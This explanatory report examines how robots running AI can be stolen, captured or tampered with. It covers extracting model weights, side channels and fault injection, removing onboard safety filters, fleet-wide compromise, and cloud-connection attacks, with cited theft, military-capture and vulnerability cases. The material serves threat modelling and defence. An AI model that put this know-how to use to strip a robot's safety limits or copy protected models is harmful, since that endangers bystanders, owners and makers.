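# Physical capture and tampering of robots that run AI

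## What changes when someone can take the robot away?

Embodied AI is AI that senses and acts through a physical machine, such as a humanoid, a robot dog, a drone, a vehicle or a delivery robot. Attackers can reach such a machine over a network, like any computer, but it also works in streets, homes and war zones, where someone can take it. The *holder* is whoever physically has the machine, whether a thief, owner, renter, repairer, second-hand buyer or army. Security researchers call it *device capture* when a holder keeps a machine long enough to open it, read its storage and measure it while it runs.

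Taking apart one robot can give an attacker remote access to others. In 2026, a researcher who publishes as tokay0 took apart a Shark robot vacuum and found the digital certificate that identifies it to its maker's cloud service, according to Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026). The maker, SharkNinja, had not limited the certificate to that vacuum, so tokay0 could use it to send commands to other Shark vacuums in the same cloud region and reach their cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. In 24 hours of watching one region, he counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers, of which 673,816 answered a probe. He tested the flaw only on vacuums he had bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*. SharkNinja says it has fixed the flaw, and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*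 (2026) dates the fix to 20 July 2026.

### What a robot carries

A humanoid or a robot dog contains much more than a robot vacuum does. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, took apart a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese firm Unitree. The main board, behind the chest plate, holds the central processor, flash storage, working memory, a Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radio, and the circuits that drive the motors. The processor handles high-level control and runs AI. The storage holds the programs for walking, speech, updates and communication with outside servers. Mayoral-Vilches copied all of the storage's contents for study.

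Unitree had not left the G1 undefended. The robot generates a new password every time it starts, and two layers of encryption protect its configuration files. But the encryption relied on fixed keys, so Mayoral-Vilches could decode the files away from the robot, and several important chips lacked tamper-evident packaging, the kind that shows whether someone has opened it. (The report withholds how he first got into the system.)

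Unitree's robot dog, the Go2, has a similar layout with more of the parts separated. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a low-level controller for the motors, a main processor, and an Nvidia module for heavier AI work such as perception and mapping. The dog also has cameras, radar, a laser scanner, a voice module and several radios. The study found that someone in possession of the dog could copy its complete firmware and change it at will. Firmware is the low-level software that starts a device and runs its hardware, so anyone who controls it comes close to controlling the robot.

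AI can run at several points in a robot's control system. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robots that run on large general-purpose models, describes the path from camera to motors. A perception module turns camera images into observations. A planning module, often a language model, breaks the user's instruction into steps, and a policy module picks the next action. Control software then converts the action into movements that the joints can make, and the motors carry them out. Some newer models both plan and pick actions.

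A thief would mainly want the *weights* of any of these models, which are the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Gong and colleagues also count adapters among a model's parameters. Adapters are small sets of numbers added to a general model to fit it to a particular job. For a robot company, the adapter may be the valuable part, since the general model is sometimes free to download.

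Not every robot has its weights on board, though. Many robot models are too large to run entirely on the machine and depend on computers in the cloud, according to *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026). Someone who steals such a robot gets the credentials it uses to reach the large model, and perhaps a smaller model that handles balance or vision, but not the large model itself. According to *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a robot's storage also holds calibration data, operating logs, saved mission instructions and credentials, which together reveal what the robot can do and how its operator uses it.

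### What stands in the holder's way

Manufacturers have a fairly standard set of protections against capture and tampering. *Secure boot* is a start-up check that lets a device run only software signed by an approved party. A *trusted execution environment*, or TEE, is a part of the processor whose memory the rest of the system, including the operating system, cannot read or change. In *remote attestation*, a device sends a distant server a signed report showing what software it is running.

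These work best in combination. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026), Oesch, Weber and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States think a TEE is most useful as a gatekeeper. The server releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the device proves that it is in an approved state. ("Edge" AI runs on the device that gathers the data instead of in a data centre.)

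A holder has two ways of working on the chip itself that a distant attacker mostly lacks. A *side channel* is information that leaks from a working chip through its power use, timing or radio emissions. *Fault injection* means disturbing a chip so that it makes an error, for example in the middle of a security check. Both exploit the fact that a chip is a physical object as well as a piece of logic. They are also why encryption in storage settles less than it seems to. The robot has to use its model in order to work, and as Oesch and colleagues point out, a network that was safe in storage and passed its checks at start-up may still expose its weights while it runs. (How well the protections hold up, and what they cost, is a long story of its own.)

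### Why a robot is harder to guard than a server

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models an attacker who has broken into a data-centre server and reached the model's unencrypted weights. Because the attacker is not physically present, they cannot copy the weights to a USB drive. They have to send an enormous file out through the server's own network connection, which the defender controls and can watch.

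With a captured robot there is no exit to watch, since the storage has already left with the machine. The holder also takes over three things that the operator of a data centre keeps:

- **Power.** The holder decides when the robot starts and stops, and can restart it as often as an experiment requires.
- **Network.** The holder can keep the robot out of contact with its maker, so that no alarm gets out and no command to shut down gets in.
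- **Time.** A burglar in a data centre has until the guards arrive. Someone with a robot in a garage has months, and can put it aside until a new method of attack appears.

In *SoK*, a survey of 89 studies on the security of humanoids, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) call these robots "perimeter-less assets" because they work outside secured facilities, where anyone can walk up to them. A data centre's walls, locks and staff protect every computer inside, but a robot has to carry its own protection, with limited battery power, memory and money.

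Someone who takes a robot can cut its network connection, but if the model runs in the cloud, they lose the model too. Reconnecting the robot gives the maker a chance to notice. A robot with everything on board works just as well offline. So designing a robot to keep working when it loses its connection, which is often necessary for safety or a military mission, also helps a thief.

### Four kinds of attacker

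"Secure against tampering" means little until someone says who is doing the tampering. Oesch and colleagues describe four attacker profiles, ordered roughly by the access each one needs:

- **Query access.** The attacker chooses what the device sees or hears and observes how it responds. Any passer-by who talks to a delivery robot has this much.
- **Software control.** The attacker controls an application, a driver or the operating system, but not the protected part of the processor. This can happen from another continent.
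- **Device capture.** The attacker holds the machine and can read its storage, measure its power use and radio emissions, and attempt limited fault injection.
- **Laboratory access.** The attacker can also open the chips' packaging and probe the circuits inside, which takes specialist equipment and skill.

Oesch and colleagues warn that the profiles are "not a strict hierarchy", so a higher profile does not necessarily include the abilities of those below it. An attacker can trigger some faults from software, without touching the device. Physical possession does not automatically bring control of the protected part of the processor, so someone who has stolen a robot may be less able to get the weights than someone without the robot who has a useful software flaw. Attackers usually don't need possession either. Of 1,134 published flaws assessed in a database that Modern Robotics & A.I. described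 in December 2026, only 8 required touching the hardware.

The Shark case fits two attacker profiles. The researcher physically captured one vacuum, but for all the others he was a remote attacker with a valid certificate.

Oesch and colleagues also say that anyone who claims a robot is secure should state the attacker's budget: how many queries or measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a maker's engineers fail to extract the weights from one robot in two weeks with 5,000 dollars of equipment. That result is useful, but it is little evidence that a rival with 20 robots, a year and a university laboratory would also fail, because the rival can destroy 19 robots while learning how to open the last. The number of devices is probably the easiest part of the budget to forget, and for a robot on general sale it depends mostly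 on how much money the attacker has.

The four profiles don't cover an attacker who corrupts the supply chain before the robot reaches its buyer, or one who steals the maker's signing keys. Either attacker can get past secure boot without breaking it, because the malicious software has a valid signature.

### Who the holders are and what they want

The most obvious people to take a robot are thieves. In Los Angeles in 2023, two people tried and failed to load a Serve Robotics delivery robot into a truck. The Star's *Food delivery robots are defending themselves with video footage* (2023) reports that the robot's footage helped police identify them. In San José, California, two employees stopped a man who was taking a restaurant's serving robot. heise online's *Attempted theft* gives no motive. Most thieves presumably want something to sell, so the robot has to work for a new user or at least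 break down into useful parts. They may have no interest in the AI model.

Owners have more time to tamper with a robot than thieves do, and more legitimate reasons. Many want it to do something its maker did not provide for. The software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI vacuum with a video game controller, and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. Although he had not set out to attack anyone, the servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. An owner may also do harm with a robot that works as designed. In October 2026, police in Cologne seized a robot after two young men, one of them its suspected 16-year-old owner, had allegedly used it to harass a 16-year-old girl, according to AsiaOne's *Police seize robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026). Nobody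 has reported any tampering. The seizure also put the robot in the hands of the police, who would be interested in its logs.

Researchers and competitors can buy the robots they want to study. Unitree opened a shop in central Beijing in May 2026 where customers can try the Go2 and the G1 and order them on the spot, according to the Beijing government's *Say Hi to Robot Buddies!* (2026). Ars Technica reports in *US distributor of China's most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026) that Harvard, MIT, Amazon and Nvidia bought Unitree robots for research and development through an American distributor. These purchases are lawful and have ordinary purposes, but they also mean that "capture" requires no crime for many models, and a maker has to assume that any serious rival already owns several units.

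Renting, repairing and reselling a robot all give someone else physical access to it. A dishonest renter could alter the robot before returning it, leaving the next user to deal with the result. A repairer has a legitimate reason to open the case, but the access they need would also be useful to a thief. A second-hand buyer wants the last owner's account removed, while the last owner wants the stored maps and recordings of their house erased.

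An army that captures an enemy's drone or ground robot is the most capable kind of captor. It can have a laboratory, plenty of time and a growing number of captured machines. It wants to learn how the enemy's robots work, how to fool or disable the ones still in the field, and perhaps how to use the captured one against the enemy.

### Four dangers

Such different holders can still do only a few kinds of damage through the AI and the software around it.

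**Copying the model.** The holder extracts the weights and runs them elsewhere. The maker loses its investment and its control over who uses the model and for what. Cancelling the robot's credentials cuts off future updates, but as Oesch and colleagues note, it cannot recover weights that have already been extracted.

**Attacking the fleet.** An attacker who captures one robot can find a key, flaw or model that the others share and use it against all of them (a *fleet-wide compromise*). This can happen even when every robot has its own credentials. If the robots all run the same model, the attacker can use the captured copy to search in private for an image that fools it, then show that image to the others.

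**Removing safety limits.** A *safety filter* is software that refuses, blocks or limits a robot's dangerous actions. If the filter runs on the robot, anyone who holds the robot and can rewrite its software can also remove the filter. Hardware limits, such as a motor too weak to injure anyone, are harder to remove.

**Repurposing** means using the robot for something its maker or previous operator never intended, such as spying, smuggling or carrying a weapon. The holder may have to replace all of the software, or may need only the ordinary remote control, as the allegations in Cologne suggest. Tamper resistance would not stop someone who uses the remote control, because that involves no tampering.

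## How often are robots stolen or captured, and is that how they are usually attacked?

Few robot thefts have made the news, and the two best-known attempts both failed. In war, armies routinely capture each other's robots. Most of the published ways to break into a robot work from a distance, which is a good reason not to rank capture as the main threat. But researchers often find flaws that can be exploited remotely by working on a robot they bought, so physical access matters more than the number of remote attacks suggests.

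### Theft and vandalism

Neither of the failed thefts looks like an attempt to get at the AI. Engadget's *A food delivery robot's footage led to a criminal conviction in LA* reports that the Serve robot's video helped convict two people in the Los Angeles case. Serve gave police the footage voluntarily and in response to a subpoena. The robot got away on its own, unharmed, and nothing in the account suggests that the pair cared about its software.

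In the San José case, the thief got the 60-kilogram serving robot as far as his car. heise online puts the robot's value at about 18,000 dollars but notes that it needs elaborate programming and a special control environment, so it would be largely useless anywhere else. That makes it a poor target for thieves who want to resell it. These requirements would matter much less to someone who wanted to copy its stored data, but that person has little reason to steal a robot they can buy. Stealing a robot for its data makes sense mainly when the robot isn't for sale, for example because it is a prototype, a military machine or part of a fleet that its maker operates itself.

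Vandalism is much better documented than theft or capture. The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) describes a year of attacks on delivery robots in American cities. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded one and pounded it, a man in Miami tried to throw one off a bridge, and three men in Sacramento filmed themselves slamming one into the pavement, in a video captioned "Protecting the world from AI". The attackers wanted to break the robots and don't seem to have kept them long enough to do anything else, but the attacks show how easily a stranger can get hold of one.

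The closest thing to a statistic comes from Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, who said that people cause trouble on less than 1% of 100,000 trips, according to Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026). This is the company's own figure and includes kicking, riding and defacing robots, so it is weak evidence about theft. Police records would probably add little, because Serve doesn't call the police or try to identify the culprit unless the situation is dangerous. A competitor, Coco, fits its robots with an alarm, which its operations manager says tends to deter tampering. Both companies told Semafor that the incidents are too rare to be a material business risk.

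None of these accounts includes the number of thefts. Police forces or insurers may have that figure, but without it nobody can say how often people steal robots or what share of the thieves want the contents.

There is even less evidence on how often humanoids and robot dogs are stolen. The humanoid in the Cologne case, which police seized lawfully, made international news (CBS News, *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police*). A stolen humanoid would probably make news too, so such thefts are presumably still rare. This reasoning is weaker for robot dogs, because police could easily record a stolen Go2 as just another expensive gadget taken in a burglary.

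### Capture in war

Military drones crash, run out of power or lose their signal, and whoever controls the ground picks them up. In Ukraine both sides have collected each other's drones since 2022, from small quadcopters to long-range attack models. There is no good public count of how many they recovered in a condition worth studying.

Ukraine has published a lot about the hardware in Russian weapons. In 2022 a Ukrainian soldier took apart a Russian Orlan-10 reconnaissance drone on video and found an ordinary Canon camera inside. Ukraine's military intelligence agency now keeps a public catalogue of the foreign parts in Russian weapons, including drones. In 2025 it described the parts of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could use AI to search for targets. The parts included an Nvidia computing module. Both armies also use and lose ground robots, but the published inventories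 mostly cover aircraft and missiles.

An inventory of parts shows that someone recovered the hardware, but not whether they also extracted a working copy of the software or the AI model. The main purpose of Ukraine's catalogue is to expose how foreign components reach Russia despite sanctions, so it would list chips and their makers even if the same engineers had copied everything in storage. A drone that can find targets without a radio link has to carry its model on board, so if the V2U works as Ukraine described, Ukraine probably had the model in some form, perhaps damaged or encrypted.

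The most famous capture happened in December 2011, when Iran obtained an RQ-170, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, and showed it on state television, apparently almost intact. The United States asked for it back. Iran said its forces had taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

What Iran got out of the drone is less certain than the fact that it had one:

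- **Hardware.** Iran plainly recovered the airframe. In 2014 it presented what it called a working copy, and Israel said that an Iranian drone it shot down in 2018 was modelled on the RQ-170.
- **Video.** In 2013 Iranian television broadcast aerial footage that it said came from the drone's memory. If that is true, Iran had read at least part of the storage, but outsiders had mostly Iran's word for it.
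- **Software.** Iran said that it had decoded the drone's data. The copies are weak evidence for this, because engineers can reproduce the shape of an aircraft by measuring it and then write their own flight software.
- **An AI model.** Iran did not need one to make any of these claims, and a drone of that period is unlikely to have carried anything like the models in today's robots.

Whoever captures a robot can also keep working on it for years. Iran presented its copy of the RQ-170 about three years after capturing the drone, long after the United States had lost any chance of getting the original back.

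### The case for putting remote attacks first

The strongest evidence against treating capture as the main threat comes from the database mentioned earlier, which covers publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched it on 2 December 2026. Only 8 of the 1,134 flaws listed required touching the hardware. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., attackers could exploit 897 of them (79%) over a network or from nearby.

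Researchers from a laboratory at VicOne, a security company, organise the Robotic Hacking Community. VicOne benefits if people think robots are easy to hack, but it has no obvious reason to prefer remote flaws to physical ones.

That leaves 229 flaws, a fifth of the total, which Modern Robotics & A.I. does not explain. They are probably "local" flaws, if the database follows CVSS, the most widely used scoring system for software flaws. CVSS distinguishes four kinds of access: over a network, from nearby, local and physical. A flaw is "local" if the attacker must already have some access to the system, such as a user account, or has to trick a user into opening a malicious file.

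Under CVSS, a local attacker may also be someone sitting at the machine's own keyboard, and a thief or repairer with a robot on a workbench could be in much the same position. Someone who has the robot can often use the remote flaws too, since it still has its radios. The 8 flaws are therefore only the ones that require touching the robot, and someone who has it can choose from many more.

The total also includes a lot of software that isn't in robots. Only 255 of the records are specific to robots, and much AI software runs on servers that attackers would hardly expect to reach physically. But even if all 8 physical flaws were in robots, they would make up only about 3% of the 255. Attackers could exploit 167 of the 255 over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything.

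Robot makers also seem slow to fix the flaws researchers find. The group could confirm fixes for about half of the robot flaws (127 of 255), compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. It judged that 81 of the robot flaws could seriously affect physical safety.

An attacker can sometimes take complete control of a robot remotely. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let an attacker within wireless range do this to Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. They said an infected robot could infect others nearby without human help. The pair had contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon.

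In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two ways to take full control of the G1 EDU, a separate version of the G1. An attacker could start one of them from within wireless range. Laflamme also showed that the attack could spread between robots, but tested this on only two robots in one room, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Unitree had already fixed its cloud service in July, which stopped the attack as Laflamme demonstrated it.

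When The Hacker News published its report, nobody had confirmed which firmware version fixed the flaws on the robot itself. Modern Robotics & A.I. says Unitree released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. He praised the company's quick response and received 6,700 dollars in rewards for his reports. Unitree handled the reports clearly better than it did in 2025.

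Military buyers have similar problems. Spain's national cybersecurity agency reported three serious flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog made by Ghost Robotics that armed forces use. One let an outsider on the robot's own wireless network steer it and watch through its cameras. As of early December 2026, the agency knew of no fix.

Remote attacks on robots are not new. The security firm IOActive (2026) says it found nearly 50 flaws in 2017 across more than a dozen robots from several makers. In 2018 it demonstrated ransomware, software that disables a machine until the owner pays, on SoftBank's humanoid robots NAO and Pepper.

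An attacker with a choice would usually prefer to exploit a remote flaw, because it works on many robots at once and doesn't require carrying off a heavy machine and risking being filmed. A maker with a limited budget that knows of a remote flaw should nearly always fix it before making the case harder to open.

### What a list of flaws leaves out

The database lists weaknesses, some of which attackers may never use. There is no public evidence, for example, that criminals exploited the Shark flaw. Two people with a truck can steal a delivery robot without using a software flaw, so the database would not include their attempt. The 79% figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of attacks on robots that are remote, which would require counting attacks.

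A public database also can't include attacks that people keep secret. *VDB Woes* (2026), a post on the blog Rants of Deranged Squirrel about the difficulties of running such databases, describes an industry that writes and sells exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. The post doesn't discuss robots, but sellers of robot exploits would have the same incentive for secrecy, since they lose money if everyone learns how an exploit works. Armies have an even stronger reason for secrecy. If an army learned how to defeat an enemy's drones by opening captured ones, publishing the method would only help the enemy fix its drones.

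This secrecy could bias the figures in either direction. Sellers presumably prefer remote exploits, which are more useful to most customers, so many remote flaws may also be unpublished. Military work is different because the researchers start with a supply of captured machines.

Researchers' choice of robots adds another bias. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. An expensive robot that few outsiders can obtain may have few known flaws simply because nobody has looked for them.

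The most important weakness in the argument is that physical access to a robot can reveal flaws that attackers can then exploit remotely. The Shark researcher started with a vacuum he had bought. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, an earlier work on a Unitree robot, Laflamme (2026) says that he and a colleague shared the cost of the robot and spent seven days working on it in the colleague's home. They found flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely. A database records only the access an attacker needs to use such a flaw, so it doesn't show whether the researcher had physical access when finding it.

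Better tamper resistance could in principle prevent attacks that look entirely remote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal buys one robot, studies it for a month, and finds a flaw that lets them break into 5,000 others over the internet. A count of incidents would show 5,000 remote attacks and no physical ones, but if the first robot had been protected against such study, the criminal might have had no way to attack the others.

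Even so, capture is not the top concern for every maker. Some researchers find remote flaws in a phone app or a cloud service without opening a robot, and a maker can fix many of these without changing the hardware, as SharkNinja did. A maker should ask how much an attacker gains from the first robot they get, and how hard it is to get. Anyone can buy a robot that is on general sale, so measures against theft do little to stop the research. With a military robot or a prototype, an attacker may have no way to start except by stealing or capturing one, and losing a single machine can matter much more.

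## Can the AI model be copied out of a captured robot?

A thief can copy a model only if the robot contains it. Some robots carry all their AI on board, some rely on a model in a data centre, and others combine a small, fast onboard model with a large remote one. Researchers have copied the complete firmware or file system of commercial robots, but there seems to be no public case of anyone copying a complete, modern control model from a captured robot and running it elsewhere.

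### Where the model runs

The humanoids made by Figure, a Californian company, carry all of their AI on board. Their control system, Helix, is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language and produces movements. The original version ran entirely on low-power chips inside the robot and needed no cloud connection, according to New Equipment Digest's *Helix*.

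Its successor, Helix 02, controls the Figure 03 humanoid and has three layers. The bottom layer controls the whole body and keeps it balanced. The middle layer connects all the sensors to all the joints and runs 200 times a second, according to The Decoder. The top layer handles language and planning. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, reports that Helix runs on two chips in the robot. Anyone who takes a Figure 03 therefore takes the whole model, though Figure may have encrypted it.

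Google DeepMind makes models for robots with and without an internet connection. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes three that the company introduced in July. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans tasks that last several minutes, and Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model that can control a whole humanoid, handles the movements. Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 is a smaller vision-language-action model that runs on the robot, for jobs where there is no internet connection or a network delay would be too long.

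ER 2 builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's general-purpose models (Google DeepMind, 2026). Developers use ER 2 through Google's online services, so someone who stole a robot that plans with it would not get a copy of the model. A robot that runs On-Device 2, however, must store that model's weights on board.

The first Gemini Robotics model, from 2025, was split in two. A large model in the cloud interpreted the images and the instruction, and a small decoder on the robot's own computer turned the result into movements, so a thief who took the robot would have found only the decoder. Google DeepMind cut the cloud model's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. Getting from a camera image to a movement still took about 250 milliseconds, but each response covered several movements in a row, so the robot could act 50 times a second.

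### What delays and lost connections force

Keeping the whole model in the cloud would prevent it from being copied out of a captured robot, but robots have very little time to wait for an answer. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026), a survey, describes a two-armed robot controlled by a model such as π0, from the American company Physical Intelligence. The model is too large and slow for the robot's own hardware, so it runs on a powerful chip in a data centre. A robot that makes ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds for each, and the model uses 70 to 80 of them. That leaves 20 to 30 milliseconds to send the camera images to the data centre and get the answer back.

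If the answer comes late, it fits a scene that has since changed. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by giving several models out-of-date camera images in a simulator. One model, OpenVLA-OFT (an improved version of the freely available OpenVLA), succeeded 93% to 99% of the time with no delay, depending on the set of tasks. Its success rate fell to between 4% and 26% when the images were up to 10 control steps old, and to zero when they were up to 40 steps old.

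Peng and colleagues then built a system that handles delay by dividing the work between the cloud and the robot. A model with 7 billion weights runs in the cloud and sends the robot a summary of what it should be doing. A much smaller program on the robot combines the latest summary with a fresh camera image and picks the movement. In training, the researchers gave the cloud model both current and old images, but the correct answer was always the right movement for the present moment. This trained the cloud model to summarize mainly what stays true for a while, such as the goal, and left the details that change quickly to the program on the robot.

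With images up to 40 steps old, the divided system still succeeded 64% to 78% of the time. On a real robot arm with one second of added network delay, it succeeded in 8 of 10 trials when the scene was still and 7 of 10 when it changed. A rival method designed for delays failed in all of them. Ten trials per condition is a small sample, but the difference is large.

A thief would get little from such a robot. Its vision program is a general-purpose one that the researchers used unchanged. The rest is a small program trained to work with summaries from the cloud model, which the thief wouldn't have. The owner depends on the cloud model too. If the connection drops, the robot can continue for a while with the last summary it received, but it can't take on a new task.

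Some skills need faster responses than a network can provide. A humanoid that stumbles has to correct its balance at once, so a walking robot needs at least a balance controller on board, where a thief will always find it.

### Why a robot can't keep its model encrypted

Encrypting the weights in storage doesn't protect them while the robot is working, because the chip needs the unencrypted weights to calculate. A neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. If a weight is 0.5 and the input is 4, for example, the chip has to get 2. Encryption replaces the 0.5 with an unrelated string of digits, and multiplying by that gives nonsense. In most designs, the chip needs nearly all the unencrypted weights again for every new decision.

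*Homomorphic encryption* is a partial exception because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the proposed defences for AI on phones and other devices. But the technique needs so much extra computing that a robot that must react within milliseconds probably could not use it for a large model.

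The key that decrypts the model is just as hard to hide. A robot that has to start without a connection must either contain the key or be able to work it out, so whoever captures the robot also has the key or the means to work it out. The maker can keep the key in a trusted execution environment (TEE) or have a server release it, but the server option requires a connection.

Published research describes four general ways to get at a model on a device:

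- The maker may have left the weights unprotected in storage, where anyone who can read the storage can copy them.
- The decrypted weights may be exposed in the device's memory while the model runs.
- Side channels such as power use can reveal something about a model's design or its weights.
- An attacker can ask the model a great many questions and train another model to imitate the answers, which produces a substitute and not an exact copy.

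Model theft is a well-established research subject. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 studies of attacks and defences for AI that runs on the user's own device. About a quarter of the attack papers dealt with stealing intellectual property, and half of the proposed defences addressed it. They also note that researchers have repeatedly found ways around the isolation meant to protect such models.

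Most of this work concerns phones, wearables and small connected gadgets, whose models are usually far smaller than a robot's. Reading an unprotected file is about as easy whether it holds a million weights or 7 billion, but recovering weights from power measurements is presumably much harder for a larger model. The evidence therefore applies well to a robot with careless storage, and less well to one whose maker has protected the weights properly.

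### What researchers have found inside real robots

Mayoral-Vilches was able to copy the file system of Unitree's G1 humanoid, which had no hardware security module, a chip that guards keys. Yet he argues that the G1's security architecture is probably the most elaborate anyone has seen in a commercial robot, and rates it above the industry average in every category he compared.

The fixed key that Mayoral-Vilches found decrypts only one of the two layers of encryption on the G1's configuration files. The other layer depends partly on identifiers of the individual robot, and he couldn't fully undo it, so he could only partly decode the files. Unitree evidently knows how to tie a secret to one machine, and a maker could protect a model's weights in a similar way.

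The file system included the program that controls the G1's movements, so Mayoral-Vilches presumably also copied any learned controller inside it. That controller can't be very big, because the program was using only about 136 megabytes of working memory when he measured it. The 7 billion weights of OpenVLA take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a hundred times as much. The G1's chat service was exchanging data with an outside server, so the language model behind it was probably not on the robot for a thief to copy.

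Huang and colleagues were able to copy and change all of the firmware on Unitree's Go2 robot dog. They list ten flaws in the robot and the services around it, including fixed keys and a fixed password, but none involves stealing a control model. They conclude that the main risks come from the system around the AI rather than the AI itself.

Both studies recovered firmware and secrets such as keys or passwords. Neither reports extracting a complete control model and showing that it works on another machine. A full copy of the firmware may well contain the robot's walking controller, but someone would still have to find it, work out what inputs it expects and get it running.

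Industrial robots had unprotected storage years earlier. In 2020 Alias Robotics, the Spanish security company where Mayoral-Vilches works, reported that controllers for Universal Robots' arms stored add-on software without encryption or other protection. It reported the same weakness in mobile robots made by MiR, another Danish company. In both cases, someone with access to the robot could copy the intellectual property installed on it. Outside companies make many of the add-ons for Universal Robots, so copying could harm a business that had no say in how the controller stored its software. In his doctoral thesis, *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) complains more generally that robot makers aren't accountable for security and leave the burden to users.

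The industrial cases involve ordinary software, not large neural networks, but they are still relevant because a model's weights are also stored as files. If a manufacturer put a valuable model on a robot with storage this open, a thief could copy the model by copying the storage, without any special knowledge of AI.

The lack of published reports of theft is only weak evidence that theft is hard. Until recently, few robots on general sale carried a model worth stealing, and robot security researchers mostly study whether an attacker can take control of the robot. Competitors and armies would also keep such a theft secret.

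### What is a copy worth?

A model copied from a robot is often worth nothing, because anyone can download the same model. OpenVLA is free, and Physical Intelligence has released the weights of π0. A robot that runs one of these may still contain a valuable adapter.

Theft matters more for closed models, which the public can't download. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) states that the model is available only to selected testers. The model isn't entirely secret, since it builds on Gemma, a family of models that Google lets anyone download. A thief would gain what Google DeepMind added by training the model to control robots.

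Training a robot's AI model is expensive, mainly because the data is hard to collect. Figure's original Helix learned from about 500 hours of people operating robots by remote control, a small amount according to New Equipment Digest. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure trained the bottom layer of Helix 02 alone on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, along with practice in simulation. Google DeepMind spent 12 months recording thousands of hours of demonstrations on a fleet of robots for the first Gemini Robotics. Someone who steals the weights gets the benefit of this work for almost nothing. They don't get the recordings, though, so they can adapt the stolen model but can't easily train its successor.

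A copied model is also of little use without a compatible robot, because its outputs are movements for particular joints. The thief can run it on the captured robot and, if that robot is on general sale, can buy more. An army that captures a single enemy robot may find it harder to get others.

This obstacle is getting smaller. Parada says that On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually with fewer than 200 examples, even if the robot has a very different shape and different sensors. Even after the longest training in Google DeepMind's own tests, the model succeeded 53% of the time on the SO101, a cheap robot arm, and 76% on a robot made by Dexmate. A thief without the developers' tools and experience would probably do worse. Google DeepMind also warns that the model has trouble controlling robots with many joints, so moving it to a humanoid would be harder.

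Copies also go out of date. The first on-device version appeared in June 2025 (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card*, 2025). In the same tests 13 months later, it reached only 7% on the SO101 and 33% on the Dexmate robot. A thief would by then have had a much less adaptable model than the one Google DeepMind's testers were using. The larger models change even faster. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026 and its successor 103 days later (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

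How much a stolen model's age matters depends on the thief. A rival company wants to match the newest products, and would also risk a lawsuit by selling robots with a stolen model. Free models keep improving too, so an old closed model may soon be no better than a free one. But a stolen model doesn't get worse at the jobs it could already do, so an army that wants drones to recognise vehicles, or a factory in a country where the maker doesn't sell, might use an old copy for years.

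### The case for keeping the model in the cloud

If theft is the main worry, a maker can keep the valuable model in the data centre and put only a small controller on the robot. A thief then can't extract the model's weights from the robot, because they aren't stored there. The maker can also refuse to serve the robot once it knows of the theft. Until then, the thief can still query the cloud model and try to imitate it, but only over a connection that the maker can monitor. These are strong reasons to keep a closed model off the robot if it does slow work, such as planning how to tidy a room.

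Keeping the model in the cloud makes the robot depend on its connection. A warehouse can have a good network and a backup. A robot in a mine, a field or a burning building may have no signal, and in a war the enemy will try to jam the connection. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that good design can make a robot tolerate a delay of a second or so, but not the loss of the cloud model for an entire job.

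Attackers can also target the robot's connection. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* describes how they might intercept what the robot sees and hears, send it movement commands, or edit a warning sign out of its camera images so that it walks into a dangerous area. Gong and colleagues add that an attacker who takes over a cloud service can feed the model false information and so influence what the robot does. These attacks are mostly hypothetical, but Huang and colleagues found flaws in how Unitree's cloud linked a Go2 to its owner's account. The flaws could let an attacker hijack the account or cancel the owner's claim to the robot.

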